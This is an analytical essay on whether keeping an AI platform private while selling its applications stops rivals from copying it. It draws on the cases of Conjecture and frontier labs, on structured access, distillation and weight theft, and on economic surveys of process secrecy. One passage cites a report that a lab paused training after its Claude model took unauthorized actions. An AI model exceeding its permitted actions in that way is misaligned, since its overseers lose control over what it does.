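# Does withholding an AI research platform while selling its applications prevent copying?

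## The plan to keep the platform and sell what it makes

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) let anyone download the finished model and earn money from services around it. Others keep the model on their own computers and charge customers to use it. A few have proposed keeping their whole platform, meaning their models, training code and data, methods, tooling and the computers that run them. They would sell only derived applications, which are products or services made with the platform that give the buyer no access to the platform itself. The appeal is that the developer earns money while giving rivals little they could use to build the same system. Evidence is needed to establish how little rivals get, and how much that matters if they can build the same system on their own.

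Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), announced a plan of this kind in April 2022. Many of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built language models and released them for anyone to download. Connor Leahy, one of Conjecture's three founders, explained the plan in a public question session, adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022). The company would sell software as a service (programs that customers use over the internet) and build it on "internal APIs". An API lets one program send requests to another. AI companies commonly sell API access to a model that stays on their own computers. Conjecture's internal APIs would instead serve its own product teams. The company would not publish its models by default, though it might release some case by case.

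Ethan Perez, another alignment researcher, asked why a safety organisation should have products at all, when donors had money to give and profitable products tend to speed up competition. Leahy replied that Conjecture had wanted an investment in the tens of millions, which donors were not generally offering to unproven teams, and that venture investors had set fewer conditions. He said separate teams could build the products without taking much time from the machine-learning engineers. He also thought the models of 2022 could already support an enormous number of products, so Conjecture could compete by trying out product ideas quickly, and keep up with the field without advancing it. He called this judgement contingent and said that $200 million a year from donors would have changed it.

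Leahy also had a separate reason for secrecy. He expected alignment research to reveal more efficient ways to train models, and wanted the company to think before each disclosure. But he also said, in defence of EleutherAI's earlier releases, that the danger of large language models came from people knowing that they were possible and that scaling laws hold (that models improve predictably with more computing power and data). If that is right, keeping a model private does less to prevent copying than one might hope, because the most useful facts about it were already public.

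In June 2023, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, by two anonymous writers, one of them a technical safety researcher, criticized Conjecture's business plan. If Conjecture found a promising product, they wrote, a competitor could probably copy it easily, or even build a better version on a stronger model, such as one OpenAI offered through its API. Conjecture would then have to train such models itself, and so join the race it wanted to stay out of, or rent them and fund a competitor. The critics acknowledged that some products are intricate or have other barriers to entry, and that Conjecture's own models might be enough for some. They did not think Verbalize, the transcription service Conjecture launched in early 2023, was one of these exceptions, since several companies already sold something similar.

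Conjecture's leadership replied at length but did not address copying. They called the document a hit piece, declined to go through it line by line, and said that some of it criticised outdated strategies. On racing, they argued that the critics were blaming the wrong party, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence by choice and not because investors demanded it.

The objection is good, but it concerns the product. A company that builds a better transcription service on OpenAI's models takes Conjecture's customers without learning how Conjecture trains its models. It has no reason to want Conjecture's platform, because it can rent a better one. Withholding a platform protects something valuable only if the platform is ahead of what others can rent, and Conjecture had said it would avoid work that pushed the frontier.

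In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in the newsletter Big Technology at the end of July 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, might come to keep their best models for themselves. The argument depends on the state of competition. If one or two labs are far ahead, they do best by selling the model itself at a high markup. If several are level, the price of model access falls, and the profit goes to whoever builds the best products and whoever owns the computing power. Kantrowitz placed OpenAI and Anthropic somewhere between these cases, with a narrow lead over Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers. Since a lab with a narrow lead is heading for a contest over products anyway, it may do best to hold back its newest model and use it to build products that competitors cannot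 build with the previous generation.

Kantrowitz said the move would probably wreck the labs' API revenue just as they prepared to go public. The plan also works only if a lab's lead lasts longer than it takes to build a product and win customers with it. If rivals catch up in three months, the lab will have given up three months of API income for very little.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disavowed the idea in an interview that same week. He said "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that he repeated the worry in another interview in August. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* states the same position, that a few institutions should not control most of the capability. Selling widely also earns OpenAI money, so its principles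 and interests align for now. Those principles would be tested if Kantrowitz's conditions held and the two no longer aligned.

A lab could also have a reason to hoard a model that has nothing to do with products. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines internal deployment, in which an AI system is available only to the organisation that develops it. It argues that the most valuable use of a very capable model may be to automate AI research itself. A lab using its model this way would improve faster, and it would be foolish to sell competitors the same help, since the income might be small compared with what the lab could gain by keeping the model to itself. The paper acknowledges that public evidence of such behaviour is limited. Its clearest example is that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, but a delay of that length is ordinary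 for product testing and doesn't prove hoarding.

### The ladder of access

A company has several options between selling nothing and giving everything away, and they expose different parts of the platform. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Training code and data let someone repeat the training. Methods are the knowledge of what to train on, in what order and at what scale. Some of this is written down, and some is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully convey. Tooling is the software for running experiments and tests. A rival also needs computers, which it has to buy or rent because it cannot copy a data centre by studying its output.

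| Rung | Example | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing sold | Safe Superintelligence's declared plan | No outputs; only what the lab publishes or lets slip |
| Finished results only | DeepMind's early AlphaFold 2 predictions | A fixed set of outputs that the developer picked |
| Narrow application | Conjecture's Verbalize | Outputs for one kind of task, on inputs the customer picks |
| General chatbot or coding agent | ChatGPT, Claude Code | Outputs on almost any subject |
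| Raw API | OpenAI's GPT-3 service | Outputs in bulk, by program, under the customer's own instructions; sometimes retraining that the developer supervises |
| Open weights | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | The model itself; data and methods only if the developer publishes them too |

The top row describes a lab whose founders say it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that the lab will probably keep every system it makes along the way internal. The bottom row is the only one in which the developer releases the weights. Anyone can download the weights of such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back. In every row between, the developer releases only outputs, and the rows differ in the amount and variety of those outputs.

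The order is rough, because a coding agent that a customer runs all day may reveal more than an API with a tight quota. How much a product reveals also depends on what its output includes. Many current models write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before the answer, but sellers now mostly hide or summarize it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general assistants, coding agents and API access. Chinese developers supply many of the competing open-weight models. The two American labs have become more restrictive with their newest systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that both were giving some models to selected partners first, slowing the release of others, or pausing some training. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says Anthropic had already sold Claude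 Fable to the public but kept Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, off general sale because it considered the cyber risk too great.

In late November Anthropic held back more. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation and lists steps the company had taken on its own. In a passage that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei says that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The six weeks in the headlines refer to a separate delay in training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its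 next AI model* that Anthropic put off training its next generation of models by at least that long, partly to tighten security around the weights.

The release pause has much the same effect on customers as the hoarding that Kantrowitz imagined, because they keep using older models while a newer one stays inside the company. But a lab hoarding for profit would put the withheld model to work at once, and Anthropic restricted internal use as well. Johnson notes that the company has also brought in outside evaluators with "employee-like access". There may be good safety reasons for that, but it means more people see the platform from within. Someone could also steal a model that isn't for sale, which is the risk that the work on securing the weights addresses.

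### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) sets out the theory behind the middle rungs, mainly as a way to prevent harmful use. A trained model is both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. Open release gives people both. Under structured access, they can use the tool but the developer keeps the file, so they get the benefit without enough information to make a modified version. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3 service. Approved customers sent requests to a model they never held, and OpenAI could monitor their use and cut them off.

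The arrangement needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. With GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses (extracting keywords), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the system, or building another one, to escape those rules. Use controls do little without them, because a customer could rebuild the model without the rules.

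Shevlane argues that publishing some technical know-how and withholding the dangerous part cannot permit only the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried a similar approach with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. They released the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text, so only users who found substitute code online could use it, and those users had the complete system. Published information also spreads, and the publisher cannot take it back, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own machines can change the terms of use later.

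Shevlane also includes versions that run on the customer's own hardware, with the weights encrypted or deliberately made hard to retrain, but thinks these are much harder to secure. A developer can also keep the model and share only its outputs, without any interface, which is the second rung of the ladder. DeepMind did this at first with AlphaFold 2, giving biologists its predictions of coronavirus protein structures but not the model.

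One objection, close to Altman's, is that this concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that open release lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. This reply seems right about regulated access, but it is less convincing when a lab withholds its best model for profit, because the developer alone then sets the terms.

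A rival can copy a model without access to the platform by collecting the answers its applications give and training on them. Engineers call this distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Shevlane discussed the problem as "model stealing" and suggested limiting how many queries each user may send. But the best customers also send many queries, so a limit that stops a copier may lose the seller its largest accounts. Selling a narrow application avoids some of this risk, because a transcription service, for example, produces little besides transcripts. Whether that is enough depends on how much a rival can learn from a given amount of output.

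### Three outcomes and two standards

Copying differs from independent arrival, though arguments about withholding tend to treat any catching-up by a rival as copying. Copying means that a rival uses the original's outputs, code, documents or staff to obtain a system that does much the same job. One way to do this is reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to work out how it was made. Independent arrival means that the rival reaches the same capability through its own research, without using the original. A developer can do something about copying, but much less about independent arrival, beyond saying nothing that would help the rival.

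Three things can then happen to a developer that keeps its platform and sells applications.

- **The product is matched by a copy.** Customers can buy something from a rival that does the same job. This is what Conjecture's critics predicted, and it can happen while the platform stays perfectly secret.
- **The platform is recovered.** A rival gets the weights, or enough of the code, data and methods to run the system and develop it further. Distillation normally falls short of this. The student may give similar answers, but its owner still lacks the teacher's weights and the knowledge of how to train the next one.
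- **The capability is matched.** A rival's system performs as well, whatever its origins.

A withheld capability can reach the public without any copying, as an episode in *AI Behind Closed Doors* shows. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. If the employee was right, Anthropic successfully withheld its model, but the public still had the capability six months later.

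Each outcome can add to proliferation, the growth in the number of actors who hold a capability, including actors without safeguards. The size of the increase varies greatly. A copied transcription product adds one seller, while stolen weights that are posted online become available to everyone with the hardware to run them.

Judging whether the plan succeeds also requires distinguishing prevention from delay. Prevention means that the outcome never happens. Delay means that it happens later than it would have if the developer had sold fuller access. The usual measure of delay is the lag, the time between one developer first reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. This measure can mislead because a rival may be a year behind for lack of chips, and would have been a year behind even without the secrecy.

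How long copying must be delayed depends on what withholding the platform is meant to achieve. Kantrowitz's hoarding lab needs only enough time to get its products to market, perhaps some months. Conjecture could have accepted rivals having better models as long as its own products still sold. Someone worried about a model that helps people build weapons would want to prevent copying altogether or, failing that, to delay it long enough to get defences in place.

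## What theory says a product gives away

Economists and management scholars have long asked why rivals don't copy successful companies. Most of their examples come from airlines, factories and laboratories, but the reasoning also applies to a developer that keeps its platform and sells applications. Some of it suggests that a rival can learn very little from a product about how to build another one, while some suggests that the rival doesn't need to learn much.

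### Getting every part right

Porter (1996), in *What is Strategy*, used Southwest Airlines to show why copying is difficult. Southwest served no meals, assigned no seats, transferred no baggage and flew only one type of aircraft. These choices helped it turn planes round at the gate in 15 minutes, which kept fares low. Continental Airlines tried to match Southwest on some routes while remaining a full-service airline on the rest. It dropped meals and cut fares on those routes, but baggage transfers delayed its planes, and it could not afford travel agents' usual commissions on cheap tickets. It lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Porter also calculated that a rival with a 90% chance of matching any one activity has an 81% chance of matching two and a 66% chance of matching four.

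If a system has N parts and a copyist gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is p^N. With 20 parts, that chance is about 36% if p = 0.95 and about 12% if p = 0.90. With 100 parts, p would have to be 0.993 to give a 50% chance. An AI platform could easily have 100 parts that matter, including the choice and cleaning of training data, the order of the training stages and the code that spreads the work over thousands of chips. A rival that knew each of these fairly well could still end up with a poor model.

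Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, made the idea more rigorous with a mathematical model. It leaves out the usual barriers to copying, such as scarce resources, to isolate the effect of complexity. In models of this kind, a company makes N choices, each with two options, and the payoff from each choice depends on K of the others as well. When K is zero, the company can find the best possible combination by improving each choice separately. When K is high, changing one choice alters the payoffs of many others. A company that improves one choice at a time then soon reaches a "local peak", where changing any one choice lowers the overall payoff even though a much better combination exists.

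Twenty such choices allow just over a million combinations. Rivkin showed that finding the best one is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a general method whose running time stays manageable as the number of choices grows. A rival therefore has to search or copy. If it searches, it gets stuck on a mediocre combination that no small change improves, and if it copies, small errors greatly reduce the value of the result. This is a stronger claim than the p^N calculation, because in Rivkin's model a wrong part also reduces the value of the parts that the rival copied correctly.

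The protection that complexity gives depends on where the connections between choices lie. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008), in *The Dual Role of Modularity*, simulated 100 companies, each making 24 choices grouped into four modules. The companies first improved their own choices for 100 rounds, and then the weakest tenth began copying whole modules from the strongest tenth. When every connection lay inside a module, the gap between leaders and copyists vanished by about round 325. When a few connections ran between modules and the copyists missed them, part of the gap remained permanently. When the connections were scattered at random, copying left the copyists worse off than before.

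Much of AI development is modular, because researchers publish individual methods that others can add to their own systems. A secretive developer can best protect the way the parts of its own system depend on one another. The copyist in the simulations also has the advantage of seeing the leader's choices, whereas a customer of a transcription service sees only transcripts. The odds of recovering a platform from its products may therefore be worse than in these models.

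### When p^N is the wrong sum

The 12% figure applies only if a rival must get every part exactly right at the first attempt. If the system still works with any 18 of its 20 parts right, the chance of success at p = 0.90 rises to 68%. If all 20 must be right but the rival can test each part separately and redo the ones that fail, it has a 98% chance of success within three attempts. If it can test only the whole system and must start afresh each time, it has a 32% chance within three attempts.

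So a rival's ability to copy depends a lot on whether it can trace a failure to its cause. AI developers often can, since they train small models to see what one change does. But some faults appear only in large training runs, where each attempt is expensive. Interactions between choices also make causes harder to trace. Ethiraj and colleagues note that a copier can fix a single wrong choice by searching further, but that further search is no longer enough to catch up as the wrong choices multiply.

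In *How Much to Copy?*, Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010) simulated companies that copy part of a system and work out the rest. Five companies each made 12 choices. Each company improved its choices one at a time until no single change helped, copied some choices from the best performer, and then went back to improving. Where each choice's payoff depended on only two other choices, copying more helped in the short run, but copying more than eight added almost nothing because companies could work out the rest themselves.

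When the payoff from each choice depended on ten other choices, copying three choices left a company worse off in the short run than copying none. In the longer run, moderate copying gave the best results, because it moved companies away from combinations that small changes couldn't improve. They then found better combinations, which could even beat the leader's. These results are for companies that all faced the same conditions. When companies shared only a third of their payoff rules, copying nothing was best in the short run. Leading AI labs use similar chips, data and model designs, so they are probably closer to the case of shared conditions, which is more favourable to copying.

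Real imitators also work this way. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter wrote in 1982 that an imitator follows the example where possible and tries "to fill in the remaining gaps by independent effort" (quoted in *Revisiting the imitation assumption*). Such a rival copies some things and works out others independently, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards how much of each it did.

A more basic problem with p^N is that a rival usually wants a system that does the same job, even if its design is quite different. In distillation, for example, the student model can differ from the teacher in size and structure, as long as customers find its answers as good. The calculation is reasonable for a rival trying to recover a platform, but it greatly understates the chance that someone will match the product.

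### Know-how that documents leave out

Even a rival with the full documentation might fail. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced. No laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with someone who had built a working laser, and talking to a go-between who had not built one did not help. Some laboratories failed even with good contacts. The builders were not necessarily hiding anything, since they did not always know which details of their own apparatus mattered.

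Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, drawing partly on interviews with American weapons designers. The designers relied on judgement gained from years of designing and testing, and much of it was not in any manual. The Manhattan Project built the first bombs in about three years. Most later national programmes took longer, although everyone knew after August 1945 that a bomb would work. The Soviet Union took about four years with detailed information from spies, and Britain took about five, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and testing for long enough, the skill could largely disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent it.

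The comparison is imperfect because the later programmes had less money than the American one and had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, which is slow whatever the designers know. The history is also much better evidence that withholding knowledge delays copying than that it prevents it, since the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had working bombs within two decades of the United States.

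Training a large AI model also takes judgement, such as deciding whether a run that has gone wrong is worth saving, but a larger share of the work exists as software than was true of lasers or bombs. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane describes how scientists routinely publish their code with their papers, and points out that the best description of a model is the model itself, its code and its numerical values (weights). Someone who obtains those can run the model without having to work out missing details. Tacit knowledge therefore does little to protect stolen weights, though it gives more protection against a thief who wants to train the next model.

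It is also uncertain how well tacit knowledge protects against distillation. Csaszar and Siggelkow argue that tacit knowledge hinders faithful copying but does much less to stop a company that copies a little to start its own search. A developer who trains a student model on a teacher model's answers could be doing the latter, since the answers show what good performance looks like but the developer still has to find a way to reach it.

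### Computers, customers and data

A rival that knows everything about how a product works may still be unable to use that knowledge. The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that the profit from an invention often goes to whoever owns its complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to make and sell it, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. One of his examples was the CT scanner, which the British company EMI invented. American firms, including General Electric, could build their own scanners and already had sales and service networks in hospitals. EMI left the business within a decade.

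For AI, the most important complementary asset is computing power, which creates a barrier Shevlane calls a "compute moat". Customers also matter, because a company with many users can launch a product to all of them at once and learn from how they use it. Some data is also private, such as hospital or bank records.

Complementary assets, such as chips and customers, can favour the copyist as easily as the developer. A large company that withholds its platform has these assets and can use them to exploit its lead, but a start-up in Conjecture's position lacks both. If a large competitor notices the start-up's product, secrecy about training methods will not help much.

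### What a product proves by existing

Rivals also learn from a product that someone has made it work and that people will pay for it. Suppose a company could spend $100 million trying to build a system that would earn $500 million if it succeeded. If the company thinks the chance of success is 10%, the expected return is $50 million and it won't try. Then a competitor launches such a system without revealing anything about its design. The company may now put the chance at 60%, which raises the expected return to $300 million, so it goes ahead.

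Knowing that an approach works also saves effort after the project starts. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002) observe in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* that someone studying a finished product avoids spending money on approaches that fail. They cite Jared Diamond's historical examples of technologies that people reinvented quickly once they knew it could be done.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out how staff should handle findings that could speed up AI progress. It treated leaking a new technique for training models faster as dangerous by default. It also applied this default to revealing that Conjecture was using, or was even interested in using, a technique that others had already published, because the company's interest would attract attention. A company that sells impressive products for long will probably give away hints of this sort.

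This argument is stronger the more a product surprises rivals. Leahy said the danger came from people knowing that large language models were possible, and that fits a time when few companies had tried to build one. Rivals learn little from a model that is somewhat better than last year's, since they expected someone to build it. The nuclear programmes also suggest that proof that something is possible affects whether a rival starts more than how quickly it finishes. A narrow application may prove even less. Good transcripts show that there is a market for transcription, without necessarily revealing that the same platform can do something new.

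### Thirty people and one secret

The protection described so far assumes that the platform's secrets stay inside the company. Conjecture calculated in its policy that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Conjecture concluded that anything it told the whole company would leak, so it restricted secret projects to named people.

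The p^N calculation applies here too, but now it works against the developer. It also assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's. Conjecture's own list of risk factors makes that doubtful. It includes long-running projects, frightening projects and having trusted friends outside the group, and the policy warns that stressed or isolated people are more likely to talk. Conditions like these affect many staff at once, so leaks are concentrated in bad times and the chance of no leaks at all is higher than it would be under independence. Suppose the company is equally likely to be happy, with each person 99% reliable, or unhappy, with each person 91% reliable. Average reliability is still 95%, but the chance that nobody leaks is about 40% instead of 21%.

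The time period matters even more, but the calculation doesn't specify one. According to the policy, a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If 99% is each person's reliability over a single year, the chance that 30 people keep a secret for five years is 22%. Conjecture designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks and left spying to later rules, so deliberate theft would lower these figures further.

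A leak rarely exposes the whole platform. Suppose a company divides its 30 people into six groups of five and gives each group one secret that a rival would need. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping their group's secret, the chance that nothing leaks is only 21%. But if the groups are independent, the chance that all six secrets leak is about 1 in 7,500. Dividing up knowledge slows research, as Conjecture recognised when it wrote that sharing information makes people more effective. A file of weights also can't be divided this way, so a thief who gets it can use all of it at once.

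### Cost and time

In practice, a business cares how much time and money copying takes compared with inventing. Samuelson and Scotchmer argue that an innovator can recover its investment if copying is either slow enough or expensive enough.

Suppose a developer spends $600 million on a system whose products will sell for two years. It earns $50 million a month as the only seller and $10 million a month once a copy appears. If the copy takes nine months, the developer earns $450 million before it and $150 million after, and just breaks even. If the copy takes three months, the developer earns $360 million in all and loses $240 million. A high cost of copying can protect the developer even when copying would take only three months. A copyist that also earned $10 million a month would make $210 million in the remaining 21 months, so it would enter the market if copying cost $20 million but not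 if it cost $300 million.

Samuelson and Scotchmer divide the copyist's work into four stages: noticing that a product is worth copying, studying how it works, using that knowledge to develop a product of its own, and bringing that product to market. Each stage takes time, and a company may have to study the original again if its own version fails. People who talk about copying a model "from its outputs" usually mean only the second stage. The copyist tends to spend less than the innovator did, partly because it avoids the innovator's dead ends and partly because technology gets cheaper, but surveys are needed to measure how much less.

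Copying a product costs less when the product reveals more of the know-how behind it. Much of the know-how behind manufactured goods stays in the factory, Samuelson and Scotchmer write, but information products reveal more of it. Some boat makers found that they could make a mould directly from a competitor's hull, which gave them the design for almost nothing. Chip makers could read a competitor's circuit layout off the chip itself, and copying became so quick that Congress passed a law in 1984 to protect layouts. The law still allowed rivals to study a chip and use what they learned in a new design, which took longer and cost more than cloning.

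An AI application that runs on the developer's own computers fits neither kind of product. The model stays on those computers, but customers receive its answers, and a rival can learn from them. Hiding reasoning traces makes this harder, much as hardware makers seal or mislabel components to hinder anyone who opens the case. How hard a system was to invent is a poor guide to how hard it is to copy. Samuelson and Scotchmer point out that some cheap discoveries are difficult to reverse-engineer, while some expensive ones are impossible to hide in the finished product.

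This analysis concerns whether innovators recover their investment, not safety. A government or criminal group that wants a dangerous capability does not need to profit from it, so a cost that deters a commercial rival might not deter them. Samuelson and Scotchmer also observe that reverse engineers generally keep their discoveries to themselves, which limits further spread from any one copy. That changes if the copyist releases its own model for anyone to download.

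### What each argument predicts

We can better judge which of these arguments is right by looking at who catches up, what they had access to and whether their system does well on tasks they did not copy. The length of a rival's lag doesn't settle the question by itself, and the value of a given lag depends on how fast the field is moving.

| Argument | Expected if it is right | Evidence against it |
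|---|---|---|
| Interlocking parts | Rivals match single features but not the whole system, and partial copies perform badly | Small teams rebuild whole systems from scattered public clues |
| Same job, different design | Rivals match products long before they recover a platform, if they ever do | Rivals match a product only after obtaining the original's code or weights |
| Tacit knowledge | Rivals that hire or talk to insiders succeed, and those with only documents or answers do not | Outsiders without such contacts catch up just as fast |
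| Complementary assets | Well-equipped rivals catch up even with secretive developers, and poorly equipped ones lag behind even open developers | Rivals with few chips and customers catch up |
| Proof that it can be done | Similar projects start soon after a surprising launch, and several succeed by different methods | Rivals take no longer to reach capabilities that nobody has shown in public |
| Secrets leak | Leaks grow more common as more people know a secret and more time passes | Large labs keep valuable methods secret for years |
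| Cheap copying | Copyists spend a small fraction of what the innovator spent and finish in a fraction of the time | Copying costs nearly as much as inventing, or takes nearly as long |

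## Surveys of firms that kept a process secret and sold the product

Many manufacturers sell a product but keep the process that makes it secret. Someone who buys a solvent, for example, can analyse it but cannot see the reactor or its settings. An AI developer that sells applications but withholds its platform is in a similar position to these manufacturers. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists asked American companies how well this kind of secrecy worked, and how much money and time a rival needed to copy a product or process. Most of the answers are managers' estimates, and nearly all concern physical goods, but they cover far more companies and industries than a case history can.

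### What copying cost

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield describes the first attempt to measure the cost of copying, a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They picked 48 new products, more or less at random, from those that major firms in the north-eastern United States had recently launched in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They compared what each product had cost to develop with what it cost a rival to imitate legally. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost of imitating the other 14.

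On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long. For about half the products, the cost ratio was below 40% or above 90%. For about one product in seven, the imitator spent at least as much as the innovator. In these cases, the innovator often had know-how, gained from making related products, that its patents did not disclose.

These ratios are much higher than they would be for a firm that took a mould from a competitor's boat hull. But they include the cost of building a factory and launching the product, which a copyist had to pay however much it learned from the original. They also measure how hard it was to match a product, and a copyist might have made an equivalent drug by a different process without ever working out the innovator's.

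The 70% figure measures the copyist's project from the start of its research to its launch, so the lag behind the original depends on when the copyist starts. If the original took 30 months to develop, the copy would take 21. A rival that started on the day the original launched would be 21 months behind, while one that heard about the project a year before launch and started then would be only nine months behind.

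In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield reported data from 100 American firms showing that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Rivals would therefore typically learn of a three-year project with at least half the work still to do.

Patents did not delay copying for long either. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that rivals imitated about 60% of the patented innovations in the 1981 study within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. They thought patenting two of the unpatented products would have made them cheaper and faster to copy, because the patents would have disclosed essential information that the innovator was keeping secret.

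### Hiding a process and hiding a product

The 1981 study covered only products. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked about products and processes separately. They surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business in 1983. Each manager rated how well various methods protected the competitive advantage from an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The managers answered for their industry so that nobody had to reveal their own firm's practices.

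The managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues gave secrecy an average rating of 4.31 for protecting processes and 3.57 for products. They rated patents 3.52 for processes and 4.33 for products. Levin and colleagues explain that a company wants to advertise and sell a new product, which lets rivals examine it, but can keep a process inside the plant. The managers also thought that taking a product apart taught a rival more about the product (4.83) than about the process used to make it (4.07).

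The same managers' estimates of copying time are less encouraging for a developer that sells applications and keeps its platform. They expected a rival to need hardly any longer to duplicate a process than a product well enough to affect the market. For a major unpatented process, the median answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries and under a year in another 22. For a major unpatented product, the figures were 89 and 25. Managers in only four industries typically said that a rival could not duplicate such a process in time to matter, and managers in only two said so of a product. They expected rivals to copy routine innovations sooner. In 74 industries, managers typically said that a rival could duplicate an ordinary unpatented process within a year.

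Managers also gave similar estimates of the cost of copying processes and products. In about four-fifths of industries, they thought that duplicating a major unpatented process or product would cost a rival between half and all of what the innovator had spent on research and development.

Better secrecy added little extra time, and one likely reason is that rivals did much of the work themselves. When managers were asked how companies learn about a competitor's new technology, they rated a company's own research highest on average, ahead of reverse engineering and hiring the innovator's staff. Some of that research was aimed at working out what the competitor had done, so it falls somewhere between copying and independent discovery. Secrecy can make this work harder but cannot stop a capable rival from doing it. Managers usually estimated that only three to five firms could do it for a major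 innovation, which suggests that copying would spread a new technology to a handful of companies.

In a comment published with the paper, Zvi Griliches objected that one manager's 5 may be another's 4. He also reanalysed the data and found that ratings of secrecy differed between industries by no more than chance could explain. The score for the industry most like AI is therefore a poor guide to how well secrecy would work for AI. The contrast between products and processes is more reliable because the same managers rated both.

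### The same question eleven years later

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, repeated the survey in 1994 with a less subjective scale. Managers estimated the percentage of their innovations over the previous three years that each method had effectively protected. The paper analyses about 1,100 of the 1,478 industrial research laboratories that answered, leaving out the smallest firms.

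| Method of protection | 1983 rating: processes | 1983 rating: products | 1994 share: processes | 1994 share: products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 3.52 | 4.33 | 23% | 35% |
| Being first to market | 5.11 | 5.41 | 38% | 53% |
| Learning faster from experience | 5.02 | 5.09 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sales and service | 4.55 | 5.59 | 31% | 43% |
| Manufacturing capability | Not asked | Not asked | 43% | 46% |

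In 1994 secrecy protected the same share of products as of processes. It was as effective as being first to market for protecting products. It was clearly the most effective method for processes, but only because the other methods worked less well for them than for products. Companies therefore relied on secrecy to protect processes partly because they had no better option.

Industries differed despite the equal averages. Drug laboratories said secrecy had protected 54% of their product innovations and 68% of their process innovations, and makers of basic chemicals said 48% and 58%. Makers of general-purpose machinery reported a higher share for products (49%) than for processes (38%). A finished chemical may reveal less about how it was made than a machine does. These figures come from only a few dozen laboratories in each industry, and answers within an industry varied a lot.

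Secrecy also became much more important for protecting products between 1983 and 1994. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. Secrecy was not among the top two methods of protecting products in any of these industries in 1983, but it was in 24 of them by 1994. They could not explain the change, but they doubted that the wording of their questions had caused it, because Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods.

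Timing may explain how secrecy can protect a product that anyone can buy. Cohen and colleagues note that a firm may keep a product secret until launch and then rely on patents, marketing or its head start. An AI developer loses this secrecy when it releases an application, but it can still keep the platform secret.

Even for processes, secrecy was effective only about half the time. This figure also gives every innovation equal weight, regardless of value. Cohen and colleagues point out that a method might protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations and still protect most of their value. The reverse could also happen and would be worse for an AI lab. If a lab kept nine minor training tricks secret but lost the weights of its best model, its success rate by this measure would be 90%.

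### Selling the output and keeping the plant at home

In 1974, Mansfield collected data from seven major chemical firms on how they expected to use new technology abroad in its first five years. For entirely new products, they expected to manufacture in their own foreign subsidiaries in 72% of projects and to export from the United States in 4%. For entirely new processes, they expected to export in 83% of projects. So they usually planned to keep a new process at home and ship what it made, which is close to what a developer does when it withholds its platform and sells applications.

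The wider group of firms that Mansfield studied said a process was harder to control once it had gone abroad. A company can buy a rival's product and check whether it infringes a patent, but it is much harder to find out whether a foreign factory is illegally using the company's process.

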